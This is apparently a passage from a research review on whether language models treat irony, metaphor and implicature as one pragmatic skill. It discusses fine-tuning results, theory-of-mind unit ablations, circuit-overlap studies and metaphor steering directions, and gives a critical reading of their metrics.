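| Test | Before training | Trained on answers only | Trained on explanations and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphors and similes (FigQA) | 62.1 | 58.4 | 63.7 |
| Figurative sentences (Flute) | 75.7 | 69.4 | 76.4 |
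| "Some, not all" and presuppositions (IMPPRES) | 39.2 | 44.3 | 46.7 |
| Indirect answers (Ludwig) | 61.4 | 59.7 | 76.4 |
| Presuppositions (PUB) | 17.4 | 19.0 | 44.3 |
| Reference (PUB) | 15.8 | 4.3 | 69.3 |

Sravanthi and colleagues conclude that what Gemma learned about indirect answers transfers to other pragmatic tasks, and report an average improvement of 16.1 points. But this figure compares models trained with explanations to models trained without them, and training on answers alone had made Gemma worse on four of the six tests. The gain on Ludwig also shows little transfer, because part of the training set reused Ludwig's questions with new replies.

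The largest gains probably come partly from learning to answer in a usable form. After training on answers alone, Gemma's F1 on the reference test was 4.3, much worse than guessing would normally give. Giving answers outside the permitted options would produce such a score, but failing to understand "here" would not. Sravanthi and colleagues also trained Gemma on only part of the data. The answers-only version then averaged about 20 on indirect answers, even though it had been trained on that task, which they attributed mainly to illegible output. If Gemma's answers on the reference test were often unusable before training too, much of the rise from 15.8 to 69.3 reflects better formatting.

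The presupposition scores seem to have a different problem. Average recall, the share of cases correctly identified for each possible answer, averaged across the answers, rose from 50.6 percent before training to 57.6 percent after. On a test with two possible answers, a model that always gave the same one would average 50 percent. Before training, Gemma was probably giving nearly every question the same answer, which produces a very low F1 if that answer is seldom correct. Training made its answers more balanced but improved its ability to tell the two kinds of case apart much less than the jump in F1 suggests.

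As a control, the researchers replaced the correct explanations with incorrect ones, and performance on indirect answers fell sharply. The content of the explanations therefore mattered for the task Gemma was trained on, but this doesn't show what carried over to the other tests. A copy of Gemma trained to write explanations for literal questions would have been a useful control.

The figurative tests are the most relevant to whether pragmatic inference is one skill. Gemma improved by about 24 points on indirect answers but by less than 2 on each figurative test, although both left plenty of room for improvement. It still made mistakes such as taking a sarcastic remark at face value. This would be expected if understanding indirect answers and understanding figures of speech were largely separate skills.

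The figurative tests may partly explain the training result, however. In these tests, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, as when "The girl was quick" contradicts "The girl moved as fast as a turtle". *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' performance on such tasks depends more on sentence length and on how many words the two sentences share than on whether they contain a metaphor. A model could therefore get better at understanding metaphors without its score changing much. The training result also comes from one small model, and the researchers did not try the reverse, training on metaphors and testing on indirect answers.

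### What different stages of training add

Developers usually train a model in stages. It first learns to predict text, then to imitate good responses to instructions (supervised fine-tuning), and then to favour the responses that people prefer. If one stage mainly improved the model's understanding of irony and another mainly improved its understanding of metaphor, the two skills would be at least partly separable.

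*The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* compares 22 models at different stages of training. Each question contains two replies that convey the same basic information in different ways. For example, when a colleague asks whether someone is going to the gym, the person might admit to slacking off lately or say, "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The model has to explain the intention behind a reply and why a speaker might prefer it to the alternative. GPT-4.1 scored the explanations out of ten by comparing them with reference explanations that GPT-4o wrote and people checked.

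Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored about 6 after learning only to predict text, while models trained through all three stages generally scored 8 or more. When GPT-4.1 compared explanations from the same model at two stages, it chose the fully trained version over the version trained only to predict text at least 80 percent of the time. Supervised fine-tuning also usually helped, but the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model did slightly worse after it, winning 43 percent of comparisons with its earlier version.

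Some of this improvement may come from learning to write better explanations. The researchers also gave several text-only models an older test of indirect yes-or-no answers that requires no explanation. OLMo-2-32B got 75.5 percent right and Qwen3-1.7B got 67.3 percent, while the much larger GPT-3 got 57.7 percent in the original study. Recent models evidently learn a lot about indirect answers before instruction tuning.

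GPT-4.1 also classified each winning explanation by its main strength. At every stage, the most common strength was identifying what the speaker wanted to achieve. Awareness of social norms became more common after preference training, which might mean that this stage particularly improves social understanding. But the categories describe the explanations, and the questions aren't labelled by phenomenon, such as irony, humour or indirect speech, so the results can't show whether a given stage improves understanding of some phenomena more than others.

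### Switching off theory-of-mind units

Tsvilodub and colleagues, who found that pragmatic and theory-of-mind scores rise together across 48 models, also tested whether the two abilities depend on the same units. They adapted a method from brain imaging. Neuroscientists find the regions people use to think about other minds by comparing brain activity during stories about false beliefs with activity during similar stories that involve no beliefs, such as ones about outdated photographs. Such a set of contrasting texts is called a localizer.

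The researchers had GPT-5 write 100 new items of each type, using the texts from four such brain studies as examples. They ran the items through a model and recorded the activity of every unit, meaning each number that a layer passes to the next, just before the model would answer. They then used a t-test, which compares the difference between two averages with the variation around them, to find the units that responded differently to the two kinds of text. They kept those with a statistically significant difference, up to 1 percent of all units, or about 1,300 in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers of 4,096 units.

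Next they set the chosen units to zero and tested the model again. As a control, they zeroed an equal number of the units whose activity had differed least between the two kinds of text. They did this in 20 models from four families. They used each of the four localizers separately, combined some of them, and tried a stricter rule for choosing units, for eight versions in all.

They had made six predictions that, if all true, would suggest that theory of mind and pragmatics share units that general language ability doesn't need. The results below are averages over all the models and localizers.

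| Prediction about zeroing the theory-of-mind units | Result |
|---|---|
| It lowers theory-of-mind scores | Held |
| It lowers them more than the control does | Held |
| It lowers pragmatic scores | Held |
| It lowers them more than the control does | Held |
| It doesn't lower general language scores | No clear decrease |
| It lowers pragmatic scores more than general language scores | Not established |

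The effects that held were small compared with the damage from zeroing the control units. By the published estimates, a model that normally gets 60 percent of pragmatic questions right would get about 53 percent after losing the theory-of-mind units and about 54 percent after losing the control units. Most of the damage therefore came from zeroing units, regardless of which ones. The evidence on general language is also imprecise, because it comes from only the two language tests in the 48-model comparison.

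The estimates behind this average also differ widely between localizers. The next table converts the estimate for each of the four localizers into percentages, for a model that would otherwise score 60 percent on both pragmatics and general language.

| Localizer | What it contrasts | Pragmatics, chosen units zeroed | Pragmatics, control units zeroed | General language, chosen units zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
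| GameBeliefs | A player's beliefs in a money game, against the game's outcome | 46% | 58% | 51% |
| LatentBeliefs | False beliefs and desires, against photographs, descriptions and mechanical causes | 50% | 56% | 55% |
| CommunicativeIntent | Ironic and deceitful remarks, against literal and meaningless ones | 54% | 53% | 59% |
| MoralIntent | Knowingly harming someone, against having an accident | 56% | 54% | 58% |

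Only GameBeliefs and LatentBeliefs found units that mattered more for pragmatics than the control units did. GameBeliefs had by far the largest effect, and the average difference from the control almost disappears when it is excluded. Zeroing the GameBeliefs units also clearly harmed general language. In the published example, the target question is about what a player believes, and the control question is about how much money he will have. Some of the units might therefore respond to whether the answer is a sum of money, which has little to do with minds. LatentBeliefs gives cleaner evidence, since zeroing its units had a smaller effect on general language, which could be due to chance.

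The failure of CommunicativeIntent, which Tsvilodub and colleagues call puzzling, is the most surprising result, because irony and deceit are themselves pragmatic phenomena. Under the stricter rule for choosing units, zeroing the chosen units even hurt pragmatic scores less than zeroing the control units.

The wording of the task may explain it. After each CommunicativeIntent story, the model had to choose one of four labels for the remark. The correct label was "ironic" or "deceitful" for the target stories, and "literal" or "meaningless" for the others. The localizer may have picked out units that prepare the model to produce those words. The chosen units were concentrated in the last layers, which would fit this explanation. A model could lose such units and still understand an ironic remark well enough to choose the right paraphrase.

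Even the successful localizers may not have isolated reasoning about minds. The researchers tested 13 of the models on entity tracking, in which a model reads what each of several boxes contains and then has to say what is in one of them. For most localizers, including GameBeliefs and LatentBeliefs, zeroing the chosen units harmed entity tracking more than pragmatics or theory of mind. The effect on analogies was smaller or less consistent. Readers of a false-belief story have to remember where an object was and who moved it, and many pragmatic questions also come with stories. The shared units may mainly help models keep track of such details.

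### Why the ablations don't separate irony from metaphor

Tsvilodub and colleagues compared theory of mind with pragmatics as a whole, so their results are compatible with either one pragmatic skill or several. They tested irony, metaphor, deceit, indirect speech and maxims with separate PragMega questions, but they report the effects of ablation only for pragmatics overall, even in the appendix. Breaking down their existing data by question type could give a first indication of whether ablation impaired some of these abilities more than others. A better test would also split CommunicativeIntent into separate localizers for irony and deceit, using questions whose answers don't reveal the category, and add a similar localizer for metaphor.

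Zeroing units is also a crude way to damage a model. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) point out in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that units are seldom at zero in normal operation, so zeroing them gives later layers input unlike any they received in training. A drop in performance may then be weak evidence of what the units do. Hanna and colleagues were criticising an earlier study whose method Tsvilodub and colleagues later built on.

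A few units have activity up to 20 times larger than that of others in the same layer, and disturbing them can ruin a model's performance on almost anything. Such units could explain why zeroing the GameBeliefs units harmed general language too. They are less likely to explain the whole pattern, because disturbing the units chosen by CommunicativeIntent and MoralIntent damaged pragmatics no more than disturbing the control units did. Researchers can reduce the problem by replacing a unit's activity with its activity on a different text, which keeps it within the normal range.

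### Grammar, reasoning and knowledge in separate circuits

Hanna and colleagues used this gentler method to test whether models separate formal language ability, such as grammar, from functional ability, such as reasoning and world knowledge. Many neuroscientists believe the human brain separates the two. Hanna's team studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and, for each task, looked for a circuit, a small set of connections that is enough to perform it.

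One task was to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. The researchers ran the model on this phrase but gave some of its connections the activity produced by "The key on the cabinet", which needs a singular verb. If the model still favored a plural verb, those connections probably didn't matter for the task. The researchers then built a circuit from the most important connections, adding more until it preserved at least 85 percent of the model's performance. For this task, the circuit needed an average of 0.7 percent of the model's connections.

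The circuits had little in common. The researchers measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections they shared by the number found in either, which gives a score from 0 (nothing shared) to 1 (identical). The typical overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks, and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task. By this measure, the models have no single grammar system that is distinct from everything else.

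A clearer division appeared when the researchers used one task's circuit to perform another task. They scored the results on a scale where 1 means the circuit did as well as the whole model and 0 means it didn't help.

| Task that the circuit came from and task it performed | Typical score |
|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.14 |
| One formal and one functional task | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

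These scores were all low, but formal circuits were more useful for other formal tasks, and functional circuits for other functional tasks. The division was sharper when the researchers built circuits from individual neurons. The connections that two tasks share may be few but important.

Low overlap between the circuits for irony and metaphor would not be enough to show that the two are separate pragmatic skills, since even the circuits for two grammar tasks overlap very little. Researchers would need to check whether the irony circuit helps with metaphor more than it helps with unrelated tasks such as naming capital cities.

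The circuits also give some support to the idea that models reuse the ability to keep track of things. The circuit for entity tracking overlapped more than most with the circuits for two other tasks, one about the colours of objects on a table and one about who gave something to whom. The average overlap among the three was 0.27. If stories about irony and false beliefs use some of the same connections, that could explain why Tsvilodub and colleagues observed damage to entity tracking.

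Hanna and colleagues left out pragmatics and theory of mind because models were generally poor at them, and it is hard to find a circuit for a task that a model can't do. The best current models are no longer poor at written irony, but the method was too demanding for models with more than about 8 billion parameters. The small models in PILAPS seemed to be mostly guessing about irony, so researchers would need either a less demanding method or better small models to find a circuit for it.

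### Mechanisms for single phenomena

Other researchers look for meaningful patterns, or features, in a model's activity. Many use sparse autoencoders, which describe the activity at any moment as a combination of a few features from a very large set. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) uses them to test whether models have slang features that work across languages. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) describes a study that found features at six levels of language, from speech sounds to pragmatics, and changed models' output by intervening on them. That study treats pragmatics as a single level, and *A Universal Vibe?* covers only slang. No published work seems to have looked for features shared by irony, metaphor and implicature.

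The most relevant recent study covers only metaphor. In *The Geometry of Metaphor*, Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026) gave seven models simple sentences such as "The sand is white" and "The town is sleepy" and asked whether each was literal or metaphorical. They found that the models' activity at the full stop strongly influenced the answer. They then subtracted the average activity for literal sentences from the average for metaphorical ones to get a direction, a pattern that researchers can add to a model's activity to make it treat a sentence as more metaphorical.

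A direction derived from one part of speech also worked to some extent on another. In Llama-3.1-8B, a direction derived from metaphorical nouns, as in "The book is a puzzle", changed the model's judgments of adjectives more than one derived from adjectives did. The adjective direction also worked on nouns, but about half as well as the noun direction did.

Li and colleagues also compared metaphors from eight areas of meaning, including temperature, taste and depth. They used a related method that finds a small group of directions and swaps the model's activity along them. In Llama-3.1-8B, directions learned from all eight areas together changed more answers in every area than directions learned from that area alone. For depth metaphors, the combined directions changed the answer as intended 91 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for directions learned from depth metaphors alone.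 The combined directions had the advantage of more training examples, but when the researchers removed this advantage in a different model, the combined directions still did at least as well in six of the eight areas.

Models therefore seem to recognise many simple metaphors in partly the same way. There may still be divisions within metaphor, such as the difference that Katsos and Kissine describe between physical and psychological metaphors in children. The direction may also not be specific to metaphor. To label sentences as literal or metaphorical, a model might use a general signal that a sentence isn't meant literally, which would also be useful for irony. If adding the metaphor direction made a model read sincere remarks as ironic, that would be direct evidence of a shared first step like the one Grice described.

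Besides prompting the model to produce the word "metaphoric", the direction can also change how the model explains adjectives. Li and colleagues asked models to explain adjectives in short phrases and added the direction while the models wrote. Llama-3.1-8B normally explained the "icy" in "icy pavement" as "extremely cold and slippery", but wrote "extremely cold and unfriendly" with the direction added.

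However, the interventions were generally less effective on explanations than on labels. In Llama-3.1-8B, the simple direction turned 44 percent of literal explanations into metaphorical ones and only 3 percent of metaphorical explanations into literal ones, even at five times the strength used for labelling. The researchers suggest that models may use a separate representation of metaphor when writing. If so, the gap that Sieker and Zarrieß found between judging and producing appropriate language might also appear in the model's internal representations.

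Models can also give answers similar to people's while organising language differently. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) had people and four models rate 240 sentences from dialogues for sarcasm, humour, idiom, slang and two other traits. The ratings agreed closely on the surface, but the underlying patterns of similarity differed, especially for idioms and Gen Z slang. Larger models in the Gemma family were no closer to the human pattern. A model that matches people's scores on irony and metaphor may therefore still relate the two differently.
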